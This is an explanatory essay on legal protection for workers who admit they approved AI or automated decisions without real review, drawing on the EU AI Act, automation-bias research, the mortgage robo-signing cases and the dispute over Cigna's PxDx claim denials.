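# Legal protection for frontline operators who report that their oversight of AI was nominal

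## Why a person who approved without reviewing may stay silent

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person monitors an AI system's outputs and can correct or stop them. Hospitals, insurers, banks and public agencies often deploy a system on the condition that its recommendations take effect only after an employee approves them. That employee is a frontline operator, someone who reviews, approves or supervises the outputs as part of their daily work and has no control over the system's design or deployment.

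Operators sometimes give nominal approval, meaning they sign off without doing the review that the sign-off is supposed to certify. An outsider reading the record may be unable to tell a nominal approval from a real one. The operator who signed knows which it was, so they are the best witness to the failure and also, on paper, the person who committed it.

Two kinds of legal scheme cover people who report their own conduct. Error-reporting schemes, the best known of which is in aviation, protect people who make inadvertent mistakes. Leniency schemes reduce the penalty for people who confess to wrongdoing. Nominal approval does not fit easily into either, because the operator knew what they were doing, did it every day, and did it because the employer expected it. The cases and statutes that follow all concern which scheme, if either, covers such a person.

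An invented example will help. A claims reviewer at a health insurer signs 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. The reviewer opens one file in twenty. So 20 signatures rest on some reading of the file and 380 rest on the recommendation alone. If a proper review took ten minutes, the day would hold 48 of them, and the insurer would need more than eight reviewers to get through the 400. Suppose also that the system is wrong in 2 per cent of cases. That makes eight bad recommendations a day, and a reviewer who opens files at random will come across one every two or three days: enough to know that others are going through, and not enough to say which. (The real dispute over Cigna's claims reviewers comes later.)

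### How approval becomes nominal

In this example, the reviewer skips the files mainly because the volume target leaves too little time to read them, so nobody has to tell the reviewer to skip them.

Human review can fail for other reasons too. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) sort these failures into five groups, based on ethics consultations with startups and checked against earlier literature. Under workflow they list too little power to intervene, too little time to react and unrealistic expectations. Under the human component they list fatigue, overload, a lack of courage and automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. The taxonomy gives no frequencies, so it cannot show which cause matters most. But a good half of the entries are conditions that the employer sets for the reviewer.

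Authority is the least visible of these. Chiodo and colleagues use the term "trivial monitoring" for a setup in which the person can only let the process run or halt it, and they expect such setups to be especially prone to automation bias, fatigue and a weak sense of authority to stop the process. An operator with full formal power to override can end up in nearly the same position if every disagreement requires a written justification while agreeing takes only a click.

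Automation bias affects even people who review the material. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), an economic model of liability for AI oversight, cites a 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which forty clinicians diagnosed ruptures of a knee ligament from MRI scans, both with and without AI assistance, in random order. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with assistance. This is a share of errors, so it does not mean that they followed bad advice nearly half the time. The clinicians examined the scans under study conditions, with no quota. A reviewer who approves files without opening them forms no judgement of their own, so every error in those files passes.

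*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which human-AI combinations did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. The combinations did worse in decision tasks but better in creative ones. Adding people to the AI made results worse when the AI outperformed the people, but the combination did better than either alone when it did not. If that pattern holds, human review helps least with the strongest systems, which reviewers are most tempted to trust. After 25 working days at 20 files a day, the claims reviewer will have read 500 files and found about ten errors, so skipping the next file will seem reasonable each time.

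The employer also has a reason to want the signature, whether or not anyone reviewed the decision. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Wilson and colleagues point out that a decision with some human involvement can fall outside those rules. They call loose use of the "human in the loop" label humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. But European guidance requires the involvement to be meaningful, as Chiodo and colleagues note. This raises the stakes of an honest report, because a reviewer who admits to approving without reviewing is also telling a regulator that thousands of the employer's decisions may have been fully automated.

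### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 specifies what oversight should consist of in more detail than most laws do. Its duties apply to "high-risk" systems, in areas that the European Commission says include biometrics, education, employment and border control. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops or sells a system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it in its work.

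Article 14 mainly concerns the provider. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
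- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The deployer must also monitor the system, notify the provider and the authorities of serious incidents, and keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions for use, it must report that too and suspend use.

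Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or a maximum number per shift, and Article 26 expressly preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. One can argue that 72 seconds a file is a failure of "necessary support", but the law gives no figure to compare it with. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, conclude that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and a quota is part of that context. According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, teams asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. However, Bauer reports that the Commission's draft guidelines would not let a deployer escape the high-risk category by adding a person who cannot in fact overturn the output.

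Timestamps in the logs could prove that the quota made review impossible, but they could also show 380 approvals of unopened files under the operator's name. Both articles place their duties on organisations, not on the overseer personally. Neither protects an overseer who speaks up, which is a matter for the AI whistleblower statutes discussed later.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III of the Act), and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products (Annex I). Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design later changes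 significantly, except that those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore run an unchanged tool from 2027 for years without owing either duty. Whether a private insurer's claims tool is high-risk depends on Annex III and on how the insurer uses it, but the example of the claims reviewer applies in either case.

### Who takes the blame

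Someone who approves a decision without reviewing it can still be one of its causes. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person who acts as a gate, without whom the process produces no decision, from one who acts as a switch, who can intervene in a process that otherwise runs by itself. A mandatory sign-off is a gate, they write, "however routine". The claims reviewer is therefore a necessary link in all 400 decisions, including the 380 they know nothing about. Baum and Laux add that effective oversight takes capacity, information and authority as well as the right causal position. The reviewer has only the causal position, which is what an investigator can see.

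*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes human operators who absorb the blame when a technological system fails, although they had limited control over what it did. This protects the system's reputation, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tanks, so the operators inferred it from another tank that stayed full, concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed human error. It came out later that managers had ignored a clogging problem for weeks and had told workers to cut corners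 when testing valves and documenting the tests, to save time and money. Testing and documenting valves this way is close to nominal approval.

Elish also gives a counterexample. When software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, the press blamed the computer. By the time the story broke, months of inquiry had already assigned fault to the manufacturer, and patients' complaints of pain had been the operators' only sign that the machine was malfunctioning. Neither circumstance would protect someone who reports a nominal approval early. No inquiry would have looked at the quota yet, so the reporter's name would be the first in the file, and the reporter knew that the approval was nominal.

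Elish says explicitly that the article covers cultural perceptions of blame, mainly American ones, and not theories of legal liability, though these perceptions may influence official findings. The concept also works best for operators who were doing their jobs but lacked the information to do them well. The claims reviewer similarly lacked time, but also signed something untrue. Chiodo and colleagues argue at length against making a scapegoat of the human, but in a footnote they make an exception for people who were provably malicious or "seriously negligent". A prosecutor would say that signing 380 unread files a day is at least serious negligence. The reviewer would answer that the employer designed the day so that nothing else was possible. They can both be right, and much of the law discussed later depends on how much weight the reviewer's answer gets.

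Ben Green (2022) places the fault with the policies that require human oversight. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* surveys 41 policy documents: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents connected with two controversial kinds of risk assessment tool. Green finds that the policies assume people can provide this oversight, although most of the research indicates that they cannot do so reliably. As a result, the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let vendors and agencies "foist accountability for algorithmic harms onto lower-level human operators". Green proposes institutional oversight, under which an agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human review works, and win public approval before using it.

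Green's survey focuses mainly on the public sector and does not show how often operators take the blame. Still, the proposal would change an operator's position. If an insurer had to show in advance that a person can review 400 claims a day, the reviewer's report would contradict a document the insurer wrote, rather than being only one employee's confession.

### Four exposures and the protections that answer them

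A person who reports that their own approvals were nominal faces four risks. Their employer can dismiss them. A licensing body can suspend or revoke the licence of a nurse, doctor, pilot or broker. People harmed by the decisions can sue. A prosecutor may see a false certification as a crime. A different decision-maker controls each risk, and a different legal tool applies to each.

| Exposure | Protection | What it does |
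|---|---|---|
| Job | Anti-retaliation protection | Forbids an employer to dismiss or punish an employee for reporting |
| Licence | Penalty waiver | Commits a regulator not to impose a sanction on a reporter, although it may still record the violation |
| Civil suit | Evidentiary privilege | Keeps a document or statement out of court proceedings or out of the other side's hands |
| Prosecution | Use immunity | Bars the use of a person's statement against them; derivative-use immunity extends the bar to evidence found through the statement |
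| Prosecution | Transactional immunity | Bars prosecution for the conduct that the person describes |

A "safe harbor" is a rule that removes or limits specified penalties for people who meet stated conditions, here the condition of reporting. Because each of these tools covers only some penalties, a nominal approver is likely to remain exposed to others. Anti-retaliation protection does not excuse the employee's own conduct, so an employer may say that it dismissed the reviewer for the 380 signatures and not for the report. A privilege can shield what the reviewer said but leave the approval log available to any plaintiff who asks for it. Use immunity restricts prosecutors' use of the reviewer's statement, but a prosecutor who obtained the log independently does not need the statement. Only transactional immunity bars prosecution for the conduct itself, and it does not bind employers or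 licensing boards.

Some operators are compelled to make a statement, under threat of a legal penalty or of losing their job. Using that statement against them later raises the privilege against self-incrimination, an issue that the case of the Uber test driver in Tempe also raises. Many employers also profess a "just culture", a policy of not punishing honest error while still punishing recklessness and deliberate harm. This policy does not clearly protect the claims reviewer, who made no error in the ordinary sense. A manager applying it has to decide whether a routine that the company itself relied on counts as recklessness.

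Secrecy works differently from all of these. It keeps the employer, the board and the prosecutor from learning whom to pursue, but it does not excuse the reporter's conduct. The recipient of a confidential report knows the reporter's identity and must protect it, while nobody knows who made an anonymous report.

### What speaking costs

A small model shows how these pieces interact. It is illustrative: the numbers are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter.

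Let S be the total penalty that the reviewer faces from the licensing body, the civil courts and the criminal courts. If the reviewer stays silent, they incur it with probability q. If they report, they incur it with probability r, which is much higher because they have supplied the evidence. A safe harbor waives a share w of the penalty for those who report. Finally, R is the expected cost of retaliation by the employer. Then:

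- silence costs q × S
- reporting costs r × S × (1 − w) + R

If S = 100, q = 0.05, r = 0.6 and R = 10, the expected loss from staying silent is qS = 5. The expected loss from reporting without a waiver is rS + R = 60 + 10 = 70. A full waiver (w = 1) removes the 60 but leaves the 10, which is still twice the expected loss from silence. In this example, a self-interested reviewer would stay silent even if a legislature granted immunity from every official penalty.

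Rearranging the two expressions shows why. Reporting is cheaper only if

w > 1 − (q × S − R) / (r × S)

and since w cannot exceed 1, this is impossible unless R is smaller than q × S. Retaliation has to cost less than the small risk the reviewer already runs by keeping quiet. Cut R to 4, just under that line, and reporting pays only if w exceeds about 0.98. Suppressing retaliation altogether does not finish the job either: with R = 0 the waiver still has to exceed about 0.92. Anti-retaliation protection on its own, with no waiver, leaves the reviewer comparing 60 with 5.

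A 98 per cent waiver is hard to obtain when three authorities each control part of the penalty. Suppose the penalty of 100 consists of 40 for the licence, 20 for civil claims and 40 for prosecution. If the licensing board waives its whole share, w is 0.4 and the loss from reporting is 46. Doubt about whether a waiver applies has the same effect as a partial waiver. If a scheme covers inadvertent mistakes and the reviewer thinks there is an even chance that a knowing approval qualifies, the expected w is 0.5 and the expected loss from reporting is 40. While the legal status of nominal approval is unclear, the reviewer faces that expected loss even if a court would eventually rule in their favour.

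An enforcer can also raise q, the chance that an operator who stays silent is discovered. With a full waiver and R back at 10, reporting becomes the better choice for the operator once q passes 0.10. Better retention and inspection of approval logs might raise q that far, and so might the passage of time. If the chance of discovery is 5 per cent in any one year, it is about 40 per cent over ten years, although few people with 400 files waiting think that far ahead.

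Confidentiality affects both r and R, because people who do not know who reported can neither retaliate nor prosecute on the basis of the report. Let c be the chance that the reviewer's name gets out. If it does, the reviewer bears the full loss from reporting; if it does not, they face only the ordinary 5 per cent risk of discovery. Without a waiver, the expected loss from a confidential report is therefore 5 + 65c, which equals the expected loss from silence when c is zero and is otherwise higher. Confidentiality can remove the penalty for reporting, but it does not add a reason to report. The reviewer would have to act from conscience, which the model leaves out and which may be decisive in real cases.

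Confidential reporting can become a better choice than silence if the operator also receives a waiver that applies however the conduct comes to light. With a full waiver, an operator who reports confidentially loses 10c, which is less than the loss from silence as long as the name leaks less than half the time. With a waiver of one half, the chance of a leak has to stay below about 7 per cent. A scheme that combines confidentiality with a waiver can therefore work even when secrecy is quite imperfect, whereas immunity alone failed even at 100 per cent.

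Leaks are also a real possibility. If only three people at the insurer review a certain type of claim, an accurate description of the quota may identify the reporter. Anonymity would not prevent that, and it would stop the recipient from asking follow-up questions. A regulator that receives a good report will also inspect the insurer, and inspectors who pull the approval logs will find the reviewer's 380 signatures a day even if nobody breaches a confidence. If that raises the chance of discovery from 5 to 30 per cent, a reviewer who was promised secrecy but no waiver has made their own expected penalty six times larger by telling the truth.

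## The mortgage staff who signed foreclosure papers unread

Employers collected nominal approvals well before they asked staff to oversee AI. In 2009 and 2010, staff at American mortgage companies admitted under oath that they signed foreclosure papers by the thousand without reading them, a practice that became known as robo-signing. *Robo Signers* (Liddell and Liddell, 2013) quotes a federal court's definition of the practice as completing such papers without personal knowledge that they are true and without verifying their contents.

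In many states a lender must go to court to foreclose. The judge can decide the case without a trial (summary judgment) if the lender files an affidavit setting out what the borrower owes. An affidavit is a statement signed under oath before a notary, and the signature is supposed to mean that the signer knows the facts.

### What Jeffrey Stephan swore to, and what he did

Jeffrey Stephan signed these affidavits for GMAC Mortgage in an office in Pennsylvania. Outside lawyers drafted them, and his team of 13 or 14 people printed them, stamped his name on them and brought them to him in folders. In several cases, homeowners' lawyers deposed him, meaning they questioned him under oath before trial. In the Palm Beach County Circuit Court's *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009), he estimated his output at "a round number of 10,000" documents a month. Six months later, in the Maine District Court's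 *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he said it had fallen to between 6,000 and 8,000 a month, or about 400 a day. The claims reviewer in the invented example has the same daily load, with the same 72 seconds for each document.

The affidavit in the Maine case stated that Stephan had the loan records under his custody and control, and that a true copy of the borrower's note was attached. In fact he had only a computer login. He checked the borrower's name, balance, interest, late charges and escrow against the company's system, then signed. He did not read the other paragraphs, check whether the exhibits were attached, or appear before the notary, who worked in the same department. He did not know how anyone ensured that the figures in the system were accurate, but he knew that a judge would rely on the affidavit.

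Stephan said that each summary judgment affidavit took him five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, 400 documents would take 33 hours, so either his estimate was too high or most of the documents were deeds and assignments that he signed much faster.

Stephan trained for the job by spending three days beside another team lead, with no manual. Nobody had taught him what a summary judgment was. GMAC did not tie his pay to volume, and he believed his routine followed company policy. He answered "I honestly don't know" when the lawyer in Florida asked whether a notary who thought something improper had any way to raise it.

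The lawyer in Maine was Thomas Cox, who had retired from practice and was defending a homeowner, Nicole Bradbury, as a volunteer. He had noticed Stephan's signature on several documents, according to the ABA Journal's *How 2 Pro Bono Lawyers Uncovered ‘Robo-Signer,’ Halting Foreclosures in 23 States*. He had also read the Florida testimony and questioned Stephan about passages from it. The lender's lawyer kept instructing Stephan not to answer, arguing that the affidavit's preparation was privileged because lawyers had prepared it for litigation. Cox got further by asking what Stephan himself did with the page in front of him. Stephan said he did not read every paragraph. Asked what he did read, he said, "I look for the figures." Cox asked whether it was correct that, apart from the due date and the balances, Stephan did not know whether any of it was true. "That could be correct," Stephan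 said. When Cox asked again, he said, "That is correct."

The session lasted 95 minutes. Two lawyers represented GMAC and none represented Stephan personally, so the privilege they invoked belonged to the company and did not protect him.

Stephan described his work in answer to questions, not as a whistleblower. His first set of answers changed nothing, since he told Cox in June 2010 that he still worked exactly as he had in August 2009. GMAC already knew about the problem. According to the Maine judge's order, quoted in the blog Musings of a Passing Stranger (2010), a Florida court had imposed a sanction over GMAC's affidavit signing in May 2006. GMAC responded to the Maine deposition by asking for an order restricting its circulation. Emptywheel's *How Much More Foreclosure Fraud Is Under Seal?* reproduces the passage in which the judge refused because corporate embarrassment was not a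 sufficient reason.

After the two depositions became widely known, GMAC, by then called Ally Financial, halted foreclosures in 23 states. Attorneys general in all fifty states investigated the industry. In 2012 they settled with five large banks, including Ally, for between $26 billion and $39 billion, according to Liddell and Liddell. The settlement did not cover criminal liability, so prosecutors could still charge individuals. It is unclear what happened to Stephan.

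### Tracy Lawrence and the Nevada indictment

In Nevada, a lender began a foreclosure by filing a notice of default with the county. Lender Processing Services (LPS) prepared many of these notices in Las Vegas, in the names of two title officers, Gary Trafford and Gerri Sheppard, who worked in California. Prosecutors alleged that between 2005 and 2008 the Las Vegas staff signed the officers' names and then notarized the signatures, so that LPS could file each notice on the day it was prepared. The National Notary Association's *Nevada Notary Found Dead Amid Tragic 'Robo-Signing' Case* (2011) describes signing for a manager as a routine business practice that becomes illegal when the document needs a notary.

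Tracy Lawrence was one of the notaries. Supervisors had assured her and her colleagues that the practice was lawful, according to *Citations suggest Nevada law permissive on ‘robo-signing’* (Miller, 2012), an opinion piece from a think tank critical of the prosecution. The piece quotes her grand jury testimony. Asked whether she had been forging Trafford's name, she said she did not see it that way because he had told her to do it, "but I guess legally if that's what you want to call it." One colleague had refused to both sign and notarize the same document, and instead notarized blank forms and let somebody else add the name.

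The other notaries mostly said they had feared losing their jobs, according to The Home Equity Theft Reporter's *Recently-Released Transcripts Of Grand Jury Hearing Sheds Light In Nevada Robosigning Probe* (2011). One was paying their way through graduate school and another had a family to support. They also told investigators that signing another person's name and then notarizing the signature was part of their job, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Nevada AG's Office Takes Down Three More in Robo-Signing Ring* (2011).

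Some newspapers called Lawrence a whistleblower, and HuffPost wrote that she "came forward". But according to a brief by Trafford's lawyers, quoted in Miller (2012), two state investigators went to her home on 8 September 2011, and one of them told her that the prosecutor "wanted us to arrest you now." The brief is partisan, though it quotes an audio recording that the defence obtained from the prosecution. If the recording is as quoted, Lawrence confessed after the state had found her, rather than reporting on her own initiative.

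She testified on 8 November, having agreed to give evidence against Trafford and Sheppard in return for facing a single count. Six days later she pleaded guilty to that count, notarizing the signature of a person who was not present, a gross misdemeanour with a maximum of a year in jail and a $2,000 fine. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Notary found dead in LV home was key witness in foreclosure fraud*, the lead prosecutor, John Kelleher, said she estimated that more than 30,000 documents had been falsely notarized; other reports give 25,000. That same week the grand jury indicted the two supervisors on 606 counts, 404 of them felonies.

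Lawrence was due in court for sentencing on the morning of 28 November. When she did not appear, investigators from the attorney general's office went to her home and found her dead, according to Lazo's *Notary in Las Vegas foreclosure fraud case found dead*. She was 43. The police did not investigate the death as a homicide. Miller (2012) reported that, after toxicology tests, the coroner's office gave the cause as intoxication by three medicines. Miller's report does not mention any finding on whether it was deliberate. More than a year later, the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Charges in Las Vegas robo-signing scheme dropped* cited the same office as saying she had taken her own life, though its description of the medicine does not match the earlier list.

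None of these reports establishes why she died. Trafford's lawyer, whose job was to defend Trafford, said that prosecutors had bullied her into pleading guilty to a crime she had not committed. The recording supports the claim that investigators pressured her, but it cannot show that the pressure led to her death.

A week later the state charged three more notaries with one count each of the same offence. *Notaries Charged In Nevada 'Robo-Signing' Scandal Appear In Court* (Thun, 2012) reported that prosecutors expected the three to plead guilty and testify, but that in late December a judge postponed the hearing to give the notaries more time with their lawyers. How their cases ended is unclear.

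Judge Carolyn Ellsworth dismissed the indictment against the supervisors on 25 February 2013. She dismissed the felony counts without prejudice, which left the state free to seek a new indictment, and the misdemeanour counts with prejudice, which ended them. The ABA Journal's *Prosecutorial misconduct allegations get huge 'robo-signing' case dismissed* reports that, according to Trafford's lawyer, the judge found that prosecutors had given the grand jury a wrong definition of forgery and that this tainted everything. The attorney general's office denied any intent to mislead and said it would consider refiling. It is unclear whether it ever did. The defence had also argued that Kelleher had a conflict of interest, because LPS was handling papers for a foreclosure on his own house. NPRI's *New robo-signing brief* records that he swore he had not known this at the time. According to the defence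 lawyer, the judge did not address the alleged conflict.

Lawrence had pointed to the flaw in the forgery theory when she testified. At a hearing the previous October, Ellsworth had found that signing another person's name was not forgery if that person had consented.

It is harder to say whether Lawrence was guilty of the notary offence. Miller argues that she may not have been, because a state official told legislators in 2005 that the offence would not cover a notary who had known the signer for years. But the legislator who raised the matter was describing a man who signs his own name when he cannot find the notary over a weekend, and whose wife then takes the document in, whereas Lawrence had written Trafford's name herself.

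### Who paid

LPS suspended Trafford and Sheppard on pay for about a year, then took them back, according to the trade magazine DS News (2013). An anonymous executive told the magazine that both had been physically ill and distraught. The company settled Nevada's civil suit for almost $5.6 million, plus $500,000 in costs, without admitting wrongdoing, as the Associated Press' *Nevada AG takes deal in lender fraud civil lawsuit* reported. The $5.6 million is less than $190 for each of the 30,000 documents that Lawrence alone estimated. The five banks in the national settlement paid far more, but for wider failures and with shareholders' money.

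Of the people Nevada charged, only Lawrence is known to have pleaded guilty. She had also given the fullest account of her own conduct, and she gave it before she had any agreement that would keep her out of court. Her employer's assurances did not protect her once investigators arrived, but they greatly helped her supervisors' defence, because permission to sign defeated the forgery charge.

### What immunity at the outset would have changed

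Lawrence's plea bargain reduced tens of thousands of possible counts to one, but it still left her with a conviction and a sentence for a judge to decide. If prosecutors had offered her transactional immunity in September 2011, she would have faced no charge and no sentencing on 28 November, though nobody can know whether she would have lived.

Use immunity would have done less for her, because the notices were already in the county's public records with her stamp on them.

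Immunity might also have improved the evidence. In the transcript, Lawrence first rejects the word "forging" and then partly accepts it from a man who can send her to jail. A witness with nothing to fear could have kept to her account that Trafford gave her permission, and the prosecutors might have noticed the flaw in their theory before they drafted 606 counts based on it. This is speculation, but the indictment did fail on that point. Defence lawyers would have told a jury that an immune witness had traded her testimony for protection, but they could have said the same of one with a plea deal.

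Immunity offered in 2011 could not have brought her forward sooner. The signing took place between 2005 and 2008, when her employer was telling her that it was legal and no prosecutor was offering her anything. Immunity that is first offered during an investigation protects a witness but cannot prompt the initial report. Formal leniency programmes, covered in the section on financial services, try to solve this by publishing their terms in advance.

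Did the state need to charge the notaries at all? Liddell and Liddell remark that the threat of jail generally produces cooperation and new facts, and people who are afraid for their jobs have little reason to volunteer. Miller, no friend of this prosecution, calls it a classic strategy to charge junior people first and turn them into witnesses against their superiors. But the three other notaries had already testified to the grand jury when the state charged them, as the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Three more Nevada notaries charged in foreclosure fraud case* shows. The charges could at most secure their testimony at a trial, which never took place. Prosecutors also have another route, since they can grant immunity and then compel a witness to answer. (The law on compelled statements comes up with the Uber test driver.)

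Cox had got everything he needed from Stephan in 95 minutes without threatening him. But his task was easier than a prosecutor's, because he only had to show that an affidavit was worthless. A prosecutor has to prove what a particular superior knew and intended, which usually requires an insider's help.

Prentiss Cox, a Minnesota law professor quoted by DS News, hoped that prosecutors in robo-signing cases would pursue whoever had set up the practice and profited from it, and not only "low-level people doing what they were told." Missouri's prosecutors did reach the executive level when they indicted DocX, a foreclosure document company, along with its founder and former president. Nevada's criminal case never got above two title officers, and the anonymous executive called even them low-level. One botched case does not prove that the strategy is useless, but in Nevada it harmed junior staff.

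### How far the comparison with AI approval goes

Stephan's office is the closest parallel to nominal oversight of AI. He signed documents that other people had written, too quickly to read them, and trusted that the lawyers who sent them had got them right. His staff did not verify the contents either. He did check the figures, but his signature certified a much broader check. A claims reviewer is in the same position when they approve a medical judgement after confirming only that the name and billing code match.

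The main difference between the mortgage signers and people who approve AI decisions is the oath. Stephan swore to specific facts, such as having custody of the records, and each was either true or false. A click on "approve" may not be a statement about what the reviewer did. To call it a false statement, a prosecutor would first have to show what the click certifies, based on a statute, a contract or a company policy. A button that reads "I have reviewed this file" is closer to Stephan's sworn statement, and an employer who uses that wording makes its staff easier to prosecute.

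The Nevada notaries are less like AI reviewers. Lawrence's stamp falsely certified that a man in California had been standing in front of her, and nobody expected her to review anything. She also signed his name, whereas AI reviewers normally approve under their own. This difference affects the argument that the employer expected the conduct. Forgery requires a lack of authority, so the man's permission could defeat that charge. But a false record of review misleads somebody outside the company, perhaps a patient or a regulator, and an employer cannot consent on their behalf.

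LPS said that its flawed signing had not led to any wrongful foreclosure. That may or may not be true, but a false affidavit can accompany a correct debt. Human review of an AI system, by contrast, exists to catch wrong decisions.

The foreclosure papers also went to the opposing side. A suspicious lawyer could see the same name on document after document and summon the signer for questioning. Approval logs for an AI system usually stay inside the organisation that uses it, so a patient whose claim is refused may be unable to tell how long anyone spent on the file.

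## Cigna's claims reviewers

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, employs doctors called medical directors to decide whether treatments are medically necessary. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica and its partner The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, which cited internal documents showing that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former Cigna doctors described signing the denials in batches, but they spoke only anonymously.

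### How PxDx works

The system is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Normally a nurse screened a claim and a medical director reviewed it, and refusing one this way could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna therefore paid many cheap claims without looking at them. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna recruited in 2010 to find savings, developed a cheaper method with a team:

1. Cigna lists the diagnoses that justify each test or procedure.
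2. After the treatment, the patient's doctor sends a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
3. Software compares the codes with the list. If they match, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If they do not match, the software sends the claim to a medical director for denial.
5. The medical director signs a batch of denials electronically, and Cigna sends each patient a letter with a doctor's signature.

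"We literally click and submit," one former doctor told ProPublica, adding that 50 claims took ten seconds. Even at the slower average of 1.2 seconds per claim, 300,000 denials would take about 100 hours of doctors' time. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which would take 40 hours at that speed, or about an hour per working day. The claims reviewer in the invented example has a quota that leaves too little time to open the files, whereas Cigna's doctors may have had the time, but their process did not include opening them. Muney said openly that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and that manual review would require hiring many more doctors.

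Cigna expected its doctors to work this way and sent them monthly scorecards of the PxDx cases they had cleared. A former executive who helped conceive the system said that the team had worried about "a legal gray zone" and asked the legal department, which approved the system. Unlike the Nevada notaries, who had only their supervisors' word that their routine was lawful, Cigna's doctors were following a process that company lawyers had approved, although it is unclear whether anyone told them so.

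One of the denials was for a $350 vitamin D test that had found a deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, even though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal.

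### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", and said it was incorrect that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It gave a fuller account on a web page, *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, where Cigna makes these points:

- PxDx speeds up payment for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures that are medically necessary only for specific diagnoses.
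- It pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks automatically, and its denials are less than 1 per cent of all Cigna's claims.
- The check comes after treatment, so it denies nobody care, and most patients owe nothing extra because in-network doctors should not bill them for the refused amount.
- The treating doctor can resubmit the claim with a corrected code, discuss it with a medical director, or appeal.
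- The technology is simple sorting, over a decade old, without algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning.
- Medicare and other insurers use similar processes.
- The savings go to Cigna's clients, and medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) again blamed "media misrepresentations". It also said a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*.

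Cigna's percentages are consistent with ProPublica's total. If 300,000 denials were 6 per cent of the claims that PxDx checked, it checked about five million in two months, which is plausible for an insurer with 18 million members. The two sides disagree more directly about money, since Muney was certain PxDx had improved Cigna's own profits. ProPublica also reports that Medicare's automatic checks reject wrongly coded claims but do not refuse payment on medical grounds.

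Cigna is probably right that PxDx is not AI in the modern sense. Its claim that software for matching codes involves no algorithm, which Cigna (2025) repeated in its formal answer in court, is harder to accept. For the doctor who signs a denial, the label matters much less than what the doctor did before signing. Cigna's lawyers were more specific about this in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where they wrote that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. They called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another.

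### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

In July 2023, patients filed a proposed class action against Cigna in a federal court in California, seeking to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Two of their claims relied on ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans. One sought unpaid benefits, and the other alleged that Cigna breached its duty to follow the plans' terms. The third claim relied on a California law that lets only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, refuse care as medically unnecessary.

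On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed the claim for benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Drozd allowed the other two claims to proceed for some of the plaintiffs. Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity, and Cigna argued that it had done so because doctors operated the system. Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". On the California claim, Drozd added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

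A judge must assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Drozd did not find that the doctors worked at that speed. But if they did, their click does not count as a doctor's decision. That helps the patients but is awkward for the doctors, because their names are on letters reporting a medical judgement that nobody made.

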